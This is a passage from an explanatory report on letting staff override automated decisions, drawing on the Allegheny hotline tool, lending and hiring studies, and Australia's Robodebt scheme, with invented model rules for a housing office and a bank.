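The right to override should be in writing and specific enough to use. It should state which decisions a reviewer can change without approval, what to do with the others, and who can restrict the right. A national agency should reserve the power to restrict it for itself, or local managers may quietly abolish overrides, as some did in Poland. The rule for the housing office might read as follows (the details are invented):

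> **Changing a decision.** You may change any decision by the housing software if the documents or the housing rules support a different result. You do not need approval for claims of up to £900 a month. Send larger claims, and any case that does not fit the form, to the manual decisions team, which will decide within two working days. No letter will go out in the meantime. Only the head of benefits can restrict this right, and must do so in writing. If the software does not let you make a change, call extension 4417.

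Someone should then try the procedure on a test case in the live software and check the next morning that the change is still there. The power to stop the whole system needs a separate rule.

Reviewers should fill in the same record whether they confirm a system's refusal or change it. The record could consist of a reason code and the document they relied on. If this takes ten seconds per file, 60 files take ten minutes. Requiring a long justification for every decision would treat both choices equally but be useless, because a clerk with 60 files would soon be pasting the same sentence into all of them. A senior colleague can check some confirmations and some overrides each month, but should sample them separately because a random sample of all decisions may contain hardly any overrides.

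The office should protect review time from other work. It should set a minimum time for an ordinary case, based on how long it takes to open the documents and compare them with the output. It should also decide in advance what to do when there are more cases than reviewers have time to check. It can delay the letters, bring in more reviewers or automate fewer decisions. If people review only some cases, the office should choose those cases deliberately and stop claiming that a person checks every decision.

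No one should have a target for agreeing with the system, including indirect ones such as staying within a certain distance of a prediction or making fewer overrides than the neighbouring office. A quota for overrides would be just as bad, because it would push clerks to change correct decisions. Managers can still monitor the override rate. If one office overrides 0.5% of decisions and another 6%, somebody should find out why, without assuming that either rate is right. Speed targets need the same scrutiny, because they reward staff for choosing whichever answer takes fewer clicks.

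Reviewers need protection when they override a decision in good faith and are wrong. An override is in good faith if the reviewer checked the relevant records, gave her honest reason and followed the rules. The office can correct the mistake and discuss it with her, but it should not affect her appraisal or bonus more than wrongly confirming a decision would. Changing a decision as a favour to a friend should not be protected. Managers can make the protection credible by also asking about errors that reviewers let through, because a reviewer who hears only about her wrong overrides will conclude that it is safer not to override.

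## When staff overrides improve decisions and when they worsen them

If an office makes overrides easier, its staff will probably make more of them, and some will replace a right decision with a wrong one. This is a serious objection to giving staff more authority, because when a system is usually right, most of the decisions they could override are already correct.

Suppose the housing software gets 950 of every 1,000 decisions right. A clerk who only just met the pass standard in the training plan would catch nine in ten errors and wrongly change two in 30 correct decisions. If she reviewed all 1,000, she would correct 45 of the software's 50 errors but wrongly change about 63 correct decisions, leaving 68 wrong decisions instead of 50. At those rates, her reviews reduce errors only if the software is wrong in more than about 7% of the cases she reviews. She would do better to concentrate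 on files where errors are likely, such as those with overtime after a fault notice.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. An office that considers a wrong refusal much worse than a wrong approval might accept more errors overall if fewer of them were wrong refusals.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Some of the best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide whether to "screen in" calls about possible child abuse or neglect, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates risk from public records. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defines that risk as the probability of a safety problem so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

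In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied decisions up to December 2017. At that time, the tool predicted how likely each child was to go into care outside the home and how likely someone was to call about the child again. It converted both predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the worker only the highest score in the case. If any child's score for going into care was 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

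After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the true values. Most of the scores shown to workers were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score the worker saw and what the worker did. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

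The workers did pay attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

They were also less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

| What the worker saw | What the tool should have shown | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
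| A score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |
| A mandatory label | Any result, right or wrong | 66% |
| A mandatory label | No mandatory label | 57% |

The later investigations suggest the workers had good reason to disregard the scores that were too low. Among the investigated calls with scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the other families.

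De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers caught errors mainly because they had other sources of information. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also made decisions without a score before. The tool gave no reasons and did not display the data behind the score. The researchers suggest that displaying the data might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers to trust it and stop opening the records. They also wonder whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would catch errors as well.

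Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later and longer version of the study, adjusted for month, worker and type of allegation. When the score was too low, the odds that a worker would screen in the call were about 1.7 times as high as for a comparable call with a correct score. But the fault did not affect calls at random, and the affected calls may have been more serious in ways that even a correct score would have missed. The workers may therefore have recognised dangerous cases without noticing that the score was wrong, which would still be a good reason to let them decide.

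The evidence on scores that were too high is much weaker. Only 41 calls wrongly received the mandatory label, and workers may have investigated these more often than they should have. The researchers also have no investigation results for the calls workers dismissed, so the study cannot show how many children workers wrongly left without help.

The workers' decisions differed less by race than the tool's would have. If the tool alone had chosen the same number of calls, it would have screened in 66% of cases involving a Black child and 51% of other cases. The workers screened in 62% and 53%. Fogliato and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the other information workers used, but a smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were better.

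An average can also hide large differences between workers. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that senior workers at a child-abuse hotline were far more likely to screen in a call, even after controlling for the tool's score. The senior workers may have been better at recognising danger or just more cautious, and the rate alone can't show which. A manager who sees such a difference should compare how the workers handled similar calls before asking either group to change.

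### Managers who overrule hiring tests and stock tools

Evidence from hiring is less favourable to overrides. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The companies introduced it at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer.

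Managers could still hire someone the test did not recommend. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to do this more often made worse hires on average, measured by how long the new workers stayed. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or poor judgement, not just because they knew something useful about the applicant.

This comparison between managers does not show that every exception was a mistake. Length of stay is also a narrow measure, because a manager whose excellent hire soon leaves for a better job looks worse than one whose mediocre hire stays. Still, managers who claim to be good judges of talent should have to show it in their results.

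Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, measured how profits changed at a car spare parts retailer when merchants could override a data-driven tool. They advise organisations to reconsider the value of giving managers this power. Fogliato and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the effect of overrides may also differ between groups of cases. They add that store managers can improve on stock recommendations by considering something the software leaves out, such as the cost of handling goods in the shop.

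Even a useful override may be a second-best solution. Columbia Business School describes a company that let its sales staff adjust centrally set prices. Researchers estimated that the company could have earned up to 27% more than it did with these adjustments by using its existing data to set a more precise price for each market. The estimate is hypothetical, but it is a reason to ask whether staff are making up for a weakness the organisation could fix.

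### Loan officers with the final decision

At a company that lends to small businesses in China's Zhejiang province, an AI model recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the colleague handling the application, makes the final decision and records the reasons.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers had approved in 2024. About 61% of these loans went to applicants the AI had recommended rejecting, and the officers generally lent more money, for longer and at lower interest rates than the AI recommended.

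Loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms. But the officers' decisions reduced the estimated profit on about 43% of loans. The table shows which factors were associated with better and worse results. The figures are calculated from the researchers' results and rounded.

| Feature of the loan | Change in the officer's contribution to profit, in percentage points of the amount lent |
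|---|---|
| The officer's notes mention likely support from the borrower's family | +0.5 |
| The notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.4 |
| The notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.2 |
| The officer and the borrower come from the same province | −1.0 |
| The officer has approved fewer loans that day than colleagues typically do | −0.7 |
| The borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.5 |
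| The officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | −0.5 |
| The officer approves the loan at one of the busiest times of day | −0.2 |

The officers did better when they used information the AI was unlikely to have. They did worse when they had a connection with the borrower, were behind their colleagues or were probably tired.

Chen and colleagues treat the requests for documents as a sign of "algorithm aversion", an unjustified reluctance to rely on software. This seems to conflict with the hotline study, where access to the original records probably helped a great deal, possibly because the hotline workers could find facts that had not reached the tool correctly, while the loan officers were mostly reassessing facts the AI had used properly. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that a machine-learning model was substantially better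 than loan officers at using recorded information of this kind. But the link between document requests and lower profit is not a good reason to stop reviewers from opening documents, since an officer may ask for a bank statement because something looks wrong, and the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers considered all the factors together.

The average gain is also less impressive than it looks. In one of the researchers' examples, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan and the officer approved 200,000. The borrower took 100,000, which earned the company 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that he would have taken half as much under the AI's limit, earning the company 3,491 yuan. On that assumption, the officer's decision earned more in total, but the AI's terms would have earned more per yuan lent, about 7.0% compared with 5.9%.

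The estimate also assumes that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would have defaulted on the AI's terms too. In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu considers this the most troubling assumption, because a larger loan may itself cause the default. He also points out that the data include only approved loans. If officers rejected applicants after hearing bad news in the meeting, those cases are missing, and the benefit of the extra information may look larger than it was.

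Two field experiments offer some support for letting lenders disagree with a system. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on trade credit in which half the lenders had more freedom to depart from a system's recommendations. Credit risk fell more when lenders had more freedom, especially for private clients without social media accounts, about whom the system may well have had less information. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

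### Experiments on people working with AI

Research beyond these workplaces suggests that adding a person to a good system often makes the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experimental studies. It used Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be averaged.

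On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI outperformed people.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). However, in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the researchers warn that dividing the task may not be the cause.

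AI agents chose the papers and extracted the figures for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The researchers also excluded rule-based systems and simple predictive models, so the results do not apply directly to systems like the housing software. Neither analysis tests the effect of giving staff a right to override.

A system that is better than staff overall may still be worse on a group of cases that staff can recognise. The hotline tool with missing data is an example. If an employer knows that its system is usually better than its staff, it therefore has good reason to discourage routine second-guessing, but not to stop staff from correcting a case in which the system has the wrong facts.

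### Whether human oversight excuses a faulty system

Green's objection is more fundamental. He argues that the vast majority of the evidence shows that people cannot reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. A policy that requires human oversight can therefore lead officials to approve a system they would otherwise have rejected, because they expect somebody to catch its errors. It can also help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility.

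In the hotline study, De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that organisations should strengthen people's ability to correct errors, because technical faults are always a risk and every statistical model makes mistakes. They oppose automating such decisions completely. But the Allegheny study had unusually favourable conditions, including experienced staff and a second source of information, so another agency cannot assume that its own staff will do as well.

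Another reply is that removing the right to override only takes away a quick remedy from the applicant whose payslip the software has misread, without improving the system. Green's argument is strongest against using oversight to justify adopting a system, and much weaker against letting a clerk correct an obvious mistake.

An agency can accept both points by giving staff the authority to override but assuming, when it decides whether to adopt the system, that nobody will catch its errors. If the system would be unacceptable on that assumption, the agency should not use it without evidence that its own staff catch enough of them. Even then, staff may correct individual cases so well that managers see no need to repair the system.

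### When an override is likely to help

The evidence suggests that overrides tend to help when reviewers have relevant information that the system lacks and can learn whether their past overrides were right.

There is fairly good evidence that information matters to whether overrides improve decisions. Sometimes the system does not receive a crucial fact. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, describes a tool that used a family's past but not the allegation in the current call. The tool could therefore miss a clear allegation of sexual abuse involving a child with no history, even though state law requires the agency to investigate it. In other cases, the system receives the fact but gets it wrong, as the hotline tool did. A reviewer who only has a different opinion about the same correct facts has a much weaker basis for an override.

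The claim that staff need to learn from their overrides rests more on reasoning than on field evidence. A loan officer can see whether the customer repays if she overrides a rejection, but she gets no such feedback if she overrides an approval. None of the field studies above tested what happens when only some reviewers find out how their overrides turned out.

The closest case is the Chinese lender, which from July 2024 judged officers on the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months as well as on the number they approved. Information about family support and business prospects then contributed more to profit, and links with a borrower's home province did less damage. But pressure to keep up with colleagues and apparent algorithm aversion did more damage. The policy changed the officers' incentives as well as what they had reason to learn, and the company reorganised their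 department at about the same time, so it is hard to say what caused these effects.

The lending and hiring studies suggest that good overrides also depend on the reviewer's motives. Even a well-informed reviewer may make poor overrides if she favours certain people or has an approval target to meet.

### Limiting overrides in one loan case

An employer can use these conditions to limit overrides without abolishing them. Suppose a bank's system rejects a joiner who wants €30,000 for a new saw. The stated reasons are that his revenue fell by 60% in the spring and that his debts are high for his income. The joiner tells the loan officer that a flood closed his workshop for ten weeks. He shows her a letter from his insurer and recent invoices, which suggest business is back to normal.

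The bank's rule might read as follows (the case and the rule are invented):

> **Changing a lending decision.** You may change the system's decision on a loan of up to €50,000 if a figure it used is wrong or out of date, if you know a relevant fact that it did not consider and a document or named person confirms it, or if a current fault notice covers the case. Record the reason and your source. Do not change a decision if you know the applicant personally, or only because you would weigh the same facts differently. Send those applications to the credit desk, along with any where something seems wrong but none of the reasons above applies. The credit desk may decide for any reason that our lending rules allow. It will reply within two working days, and we will not send a decision or pay out any money until it does. After six and 12 months, we will tell you whether customers are repaying the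 loans you approved against the system's advice.

A loan officer may take into account a flood that reduced a joiner's revenue, because the system did not know about it and the insurer's letter confirms it. The flood explains only the fall in revenue, so she still has to check whether his debts are acceptable at his normal income. If they are, she can approve the loan. If they are not but she thinks he is a good risk anyway, she has to send the application to the credit desk. She also has to send it there if the joiner is her cousin, however good his documents are.

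These limits would stop some good overrides. The hotline workers saw only a score, so they could not have identified the wrong figure, even when they were right to disregard the result. An experienced loan officer may notice that an applicant looks at his companion before answering every question, and suspect that he is borrowing under pressure, but have no document to prove it. The credit desk can take up such cases, but only if the officer thinks her suspicion is worth sending on and someone there takes it seriously.

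Requiring confirmation also favours people with good paperwork. A joiner whose customers pay in cash may have lost just as much business in the flood but be unable to show that it has recovered. The bank should accept other evidence where it can, such as a supplier's confirmation that the joiner is ordering timber again. Officers may also learn which reasons get a loan approved, so somebody needs to check a sample of the sources.

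The limits do not help when the system has the right facts but applies a bad criterion, such as the German bank's requirement of six months' residence. An officer could confirm that the arrival date was correct and still believe the requirement was unfair or a poor guide to repayment. Under the rule above, she could not approve the loan herself, and the credit desk could approve it only if the lending rules allowed it.

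## Reporting errors so that the system is repaired: the Robodebt case

An override corrects one applicant's decision but doesn't fix the software, which will repeat the error. If the overtime fault causes 30 wrong refusals a week across six benefits offices and clerks catch ten of them each week, 160 people will have wrongly gone without housing support after eight weeks.

Careful corrections can hide the fault in the system. Once a clerk reverses a refusal, the person affected has no reason to complain, and each clerk sees only one or two odd cases. Going from correcting individual cases to repairing the system takes seven steps.

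1. Report: the clerk tells someone about the error as well as correcting it.
2. Link: someone checks whether other cases show the same error, which the helpline in the Horizon scandal apparently did not do.
3. Diagnosis: someone finds the cause.
4. Restriction: a person with the power to do so holds the letters, switches off a rule or stops the software.
5. Repair: the supplier or the office changes the software and tests the change.
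6. Search: the office finds the people whom the fault has already harmed and puts their cases right.
7. Answer: someone tells the clerk what happened to her report.

The order can vary. If the harm is serious, the office should restrict the software before it knows the cause.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff corrected many individual debts and several employees reported what was wrong. But the government kept using the same method to calculate debts for more than four years.

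### How income averaging created false debts

The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits. Under Robodebt, DHS compared the income people had declared to Centrelink with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, and demanded repayment where it calculated an overpayment. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 and lists several versions. The best known, the Online Compliance Intervention, began with about 1,000 people in July 2016 and expanded in September.

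A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax data gave only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. If she did not supply fortnightly figures, the software divided the total evenly across the period.

In a simplified, invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for the other 13. Her employer reports that it paid her A$26,000 and gives the whole year as her period of employment. The software therefore spreads her pay evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,850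 in total, although she owes nothing.

Accurate employment dates would have prevented that error, but irregular pay could cause another. Suppose a security guard earns A$3,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next. He should get no benefit in the first fortnight and A$500 in the second. Averaging treats him as earning A$1,500 in each, which is too much to receive any benefit, and so creates a false debt of A$500. If he earned A$1,000 and then nothing, averaging would allow him A$600 over the two fortnights, slightly more than the correct A$550.

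The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about Australian government agencies. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017), the acting ombudsman, found that some debts were too high and others too low. DHS told him it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low. Yet a DHS analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023).

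That summary covers the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The commission's own overview, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), cites DHS figures showing that 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017. They made up 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### The tasks that moved to software and recipients

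Before Robodebt, DHS used mismatches in the data only to decide which cases to investigate. The comparison produced roughly 300,000 mismatches a year, and compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. DHS guidelines allowed an officer to average someone's income only after trying "every possible means" of finding out the actual amounts.

The work changed in two stages, which this table sets out using Glenn's account.

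| Task | Before July 2015 | July 2015 to June 2016 | Online system from July 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacting the recipient | A compliance officer, if necessary | A letter asks the recipient to ring the compliance team | The software sends a letter asking the recipient to go online |
| Obtaining fortnightly earnings | The recipient; if that fails, the officer asks the employer | The recipient | The recipient |
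| Entering the earnings | The officer | The officer | The recipient |
| Deciding to average | The officer, as a last resort | The officer, if the recipient's answer is missing or incomplete | The software, if the recipient's answer is missing or incomplete |
| Calculating the debt | The officer, with a calculation program | The officer | The software |
| Handling entries the software rejects | Not needed | Not needed | The officer |

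In 2015, while people were still doing the calculations, officers stopped making the most important check, which was asking employers for payroll records. Recipients had no legal power to demand these records, and some employers had closed. But anyone who responded still spoke to an officer, who could consider their explanation and use judgement. A year later, many recipients dealt only with a website. DHS expected to carry out about 783,000 of these reviews in 2016–17.

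### What DHS told and trained its staff to do

DHS needed recipients to use the website because the predicted savings depended on it. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, DHS deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters and told compliance officers to direct people online. Glenn found that many complainants' records also had a note for staff to refer the customer to their online account.

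Without the number, people rang Centrelink's general lines or went to a local office. Staff there had instructions to answer general enquiries, help people register online and pass those who needed more help to the compliance line. DHS concentrated its detailed training on the compliance teams. Its messages to other staff lacked the detail that might have helped them understand what recipients saw on the screen.

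One man, whom Glenn calls Mr J, rang about a possible overpayment. After more than 47 minutes on the phone, a staff member told him there seemed to be an error in the calculation and he did not need to do anything. Two days later he still received a demand for A$92.28. DHS removed the debt after he gave his earnings over the phone, and later acknowledged that its officers' inability to explain the figure pointed to "a knowledge gap".

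### Errors that training could fix, and the unlawfulness that it could not

Better training would probably have helped Ms H, another complainant. She had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. The software therefore averaged her pay over the full year, and DHS demanded A$5,874.53.

She uploaded bank statements and an employment contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked for the employer all year. Other staff sent her back to the website or asked for payslips from a business that had since changed hands several times. Centrelink's records already showed that she had left, which it had confirmed with the employer in December 2010. Her debt was reduced to zero in January 2017, after a manual reassessment.

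An officer settling the case in November 2016 needed to know that DHS accepted bank statements, that a dispute about a job required a manual check, and that the old file might contain the answer. Staff can be taught all of this, but some also lacked the power to act on what they knew. An inquiry report quoted by Barnold Law (2022) uses the case of a disability pensioner with a brain injury to illustrate that employees could not override automated processes.

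The software also had ordinary defects. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Programmers could repair these defects, and trained staff could correct the results in the meantime.

But the scheme was also unlawful, and training could not fix that. The Social Security Act based a person's entitlement on actual fortnightly income. An average could not by itself prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not prove a debt. An officer who followed her instructions without error would still have raised debts with no legal basis. The average might be right for someone with steady pay, but DHS would still have needed evidence that the pay was steady.

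The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says that averaging, as DHS used it, had two separate failings. It did not give accurate results, and it did not comply with the act. An officer could avoid both problems in one case by obtaining payslips, but she could not change the rule for everyone else.

### What happened to the warnings

Some warnings came before the scheme started. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the DHS compliance branch, had reservations that year about the lack of testing. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said DHS would not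 change how it assessed income.

In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients never responded to DHS. This should have been alarming, because the software would later average the income of anyone who did not respond. Officials drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, but never sent it. The commission thought she might have heard the results orally, or that staff had been afraid to give her bad news.

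Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw how the new process affected individual cases and was concerned that it could not find all the information needed to investigate a mismatch and calculate a debt. According to the Attorney-General's Department, she told her supervisor and the Compliance Help Desk in early 2016, and also told her assistant director and director.

On 25 January 2017, amid heavy press criticism, Campbell emailed staff assuring them that DHS had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote to her the same day. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten* reports that Taylor warned Campbell that she was being "misled" and that the government was raising debts that did not exist. The commission found that Campbell's assurance was false and that she failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor resigned that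 July.

Taylor easily found people to tell, and some were senior enough to act. But she needed someone whose job was to investigate her report and give her an answer.

The Canberra Times reported that other public servants also told the commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously. Johnson (2023) describes anonymous submissions in which front-line staff said that they and their managers had known the debt recovery was illegal. These submissions cannot show how many staff knew, because they came only from people who chose to write and their anonymity makes them hard to check. They are better evidence of fear, since the writers withheld their names out of worry about repercussions.

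Officials with more influence than Taylor did no better. In 2017 a director at the tax office asked DHS to "cease and desist" from using the office's data until DHS gave assurances about that use. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reports that DHS insisted on continuing.

In January 2017 the acting secretary of DHS asked for legal advice on averaging. The royal commission found that Campbell told staff to stop responding to the request because she was concerned that the ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated six people connected with the scheme. It was satisfied that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct, according to a statement by Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

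The ombudsman's investigation might have ended the scheme, but Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate on the information DHS had, and did not question whether averaging was lawful. Ministers then cited his report as proof that it was lawful. The royal commission found that both departments had acted to deceive his office. His report is therefore a poor guide to whether the debts were valid, but it is still useful on training and service, where it draws on individual complaints.

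### Corrections that left the method in place

DHS corrected debts throughout this period. Among the complainants in Glenn's report, Ms D's debt fell from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21 after an employee used her payslips, and Mr S's fell from A$3,777.43 to zero. Glenn suggests that DHS received few complaints partly because it solved people's problems through reassessments like these, which it did not record as complaints. Thousands of corrected averages could have revealed the fault only if someone had counted them.

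DHS analysed its complaints in January 2017 and made improvements in response. The main themes were confusing letters, uncertainty about what to do and calls to the wrong unit. A category such as "confusing letter" records what bothered the customer, but not whether the debt was wrong or why.

The same thing happened at the tribunal that heard appeals. Some of its members set debts aside because an average could not prove that a person owed money. DHS followed the tribunal's orders in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

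In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised DHS that averaging could not establish the debt. DHS chose to recalculate her debt as zero from other evidence and hope that the case would end, rather than defend the method and get a ruling. An organisation that wants to keep a faulty system can correct one case to avoid correcting the rest.

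While that case was under way, DHS also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not support a debt without further evidence of steady income. On 19 November, almost three years after Taylor's email to Campbell, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data. The Australian Government notes in its response to the commission that most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017. The version of the scheme that began then accounted for 681,292 reviews.

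### What better training and communication achieved

In 2017, Glenn recommended that DHS continue training its specialists, give all other service staff regular updates, and change the note that sent customers back to the website. He also asked it to record what it learned from complaints and internal reviews and use those lessons to improve the system. Two years later, the ombudsman checked the department's progress.

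Manthorpe (2019), in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, found improvements. DHS had new guidance on using its legal powers to help people who could not get their own income records, and it reinforced it in staff training and messages. Before DHS could raise a debt against someone who had not responded to the initial letter, it had to confirm that the letter had arrived, and a compliance officer had to try to call at least twice. The share of debts that DHS reduced or cancelled after people contacted it fell from about 16% to about 8%.

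The fall suggests that fewer of the debts were obviously wrong. But the figure counts an error only if the person contacted DHS and got the debt changed, so it misses everyone who paid or gave up.

The letters still did not clearly explain averaging or how it could affect a debt, and the practice continued. Manthorpe's report covered only whether the departments had carried out the earlier recommendations. According to the royal commission, DHS had persuaded the ombudsman not to mention the legality of averaging in the report. Staff could now give people more help with the scheme, but it was still unlawful.

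DHS also made little effort to find people it had already harmed. The original online system had often added a 10% recovery fee automatically. DHS wrote to 114,653 people to tell them they could ask for a review of their debt and the fee. Of these, 4,857 got in touch and 707 (about 0.6% of those sent the letter) asked for a review. Some recipients had probably moved, and the letter did not explain why DHS had charged the fee.

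In 2020 the government took responsibility for finding the affected debts. It promised to refund or cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. An organisation that has found a fault in its own system usually knows which cases the fault could have affected, so it should reopen them without waiting for people to ask.

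### Building a route from a report to a repair

The royal commission recommended that Services Australia, the successor to DHS, consult front-line staff when it designs new programmes, and that managers have a process for reviewing and responding to staff feedback. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. Both recommendations described here are sensible, but they do not specify who must respond, how quickly, or who can stop the system. The measures below add those details. They are based on the failures in this case rather than on a trial, so an office should record how long each repair takes and whether the fault returns.

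Staff in call centres, local offices and specialist teams should all have the same place to report a suspected fault. The form should take about a minute to complete and ask for the case number, what looks wrong and which document shows it. Software can also create a report automatically whenever a reviewer overrides a decision, so that errors corrected in individual cases are also recorded.

Deadlines make someone responsible for acting on a report. The office might acknowledge the report within one working day, check for similar cases within two and explain its decision within ten. If the office misses a deadline, the report should go automatically to someone more senior who does not run the system.

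All the reports should go into a shared fault log that staff can search. The log for the overtime fault in the housing software might look like this (the details are invented).

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | 5 March: a clerk reports two refusals in which the income figure matches a month with overtime. |
| Link | 6 March: the income rules team finds 212 refusals since the update on 2 March that give the reason "income over limit". It checks 40, and 11 show the same error. |
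| Restriction | 9 March: the operations manager holds all new refusal letters that give this reason. Staff receive fault notice 14. |
| Diagnosis | 12 March: when the software cannot read an earlier payslip, it uses only the latest one. Bonuses cause the same error. |
| Repair | 18 March: the supplier changes the software. It now gives the right result in all 11 cases and in 40 other old claims. |
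| Search | 20 March: the team has reopened all 212 refusals, approved 58 claims and paid the arrears. |
| Answer | 20 March: the team tells the clerk the cause and the number of people affected. |

If managers decide not to fix a reported problem, the log should record who decided and why. DHS could easily have closed a report about averaging as "working as designed". Auditors and the ombudsman should therefore be able to read the log. A report that a rule may be unlawful should go to a lawyer outside the team that runs the system, who should have to answer in writing.

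A named person also needs the power to suspend the system. The tax office director could ask DHS to stop, but DHS could refuse. Whoever holds the power should not have to meet a savings target that depends on the software. The Robodebt measure was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the royal commission concluded that the focus on savings meant stopping was never an option. The housing office's rule might read as follows (again invented):

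> **Stopping the software.** Call extension 4417 if you suspect that the software is making the same mistake in more than one case. You do not need to know the cause. Within four working hours, Ruth Cole, or Sam Price if she is away, will decide whether to hold letters, switch off a rule or stop the software. They do not need anyone's approval. If neither has decided by then, the software will hold all refusals that give the same reason. The head of benefits can restart the software once it has passed a test on the cases you reported.

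Staff are unlikely to use their power to stop the software if claims then pile up. The office needs a manual fallback that it has tested in advance. If the software decides 300 claims a day and ten clerks can each decide 12 by hand, 180 will be left undecided on the first day. The office should choose in advance which claims come first, such as those from people facing eviction. It can also hold only the refusals and let approvals go out. Suspending Robodebt would have been easier, because pausing demands for repayment doesn't leave people without rent money.

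Finally, staff need protection from retaliation when they report a fault, as they do when they override a decision in good faith. The protection should cover mistaken reports, since a clerk who has seen two odd cases cannot know whether there is a pattern. It should also cover reports to an ombudsman or another outside body if the office does not answer. But protection alone would not have got Taylor an answer, since the accounts of her case describe managers who failed to listen, not managers who punished her.

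### What a benefits office can learn from Toyota's assembly lines

Toyota's car factories give ordinary workers the right to call for a stop. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which lights a signal and summons the team leader. If the two of them cannot solve the problem before the car reaches a set point on the line, the line stops.

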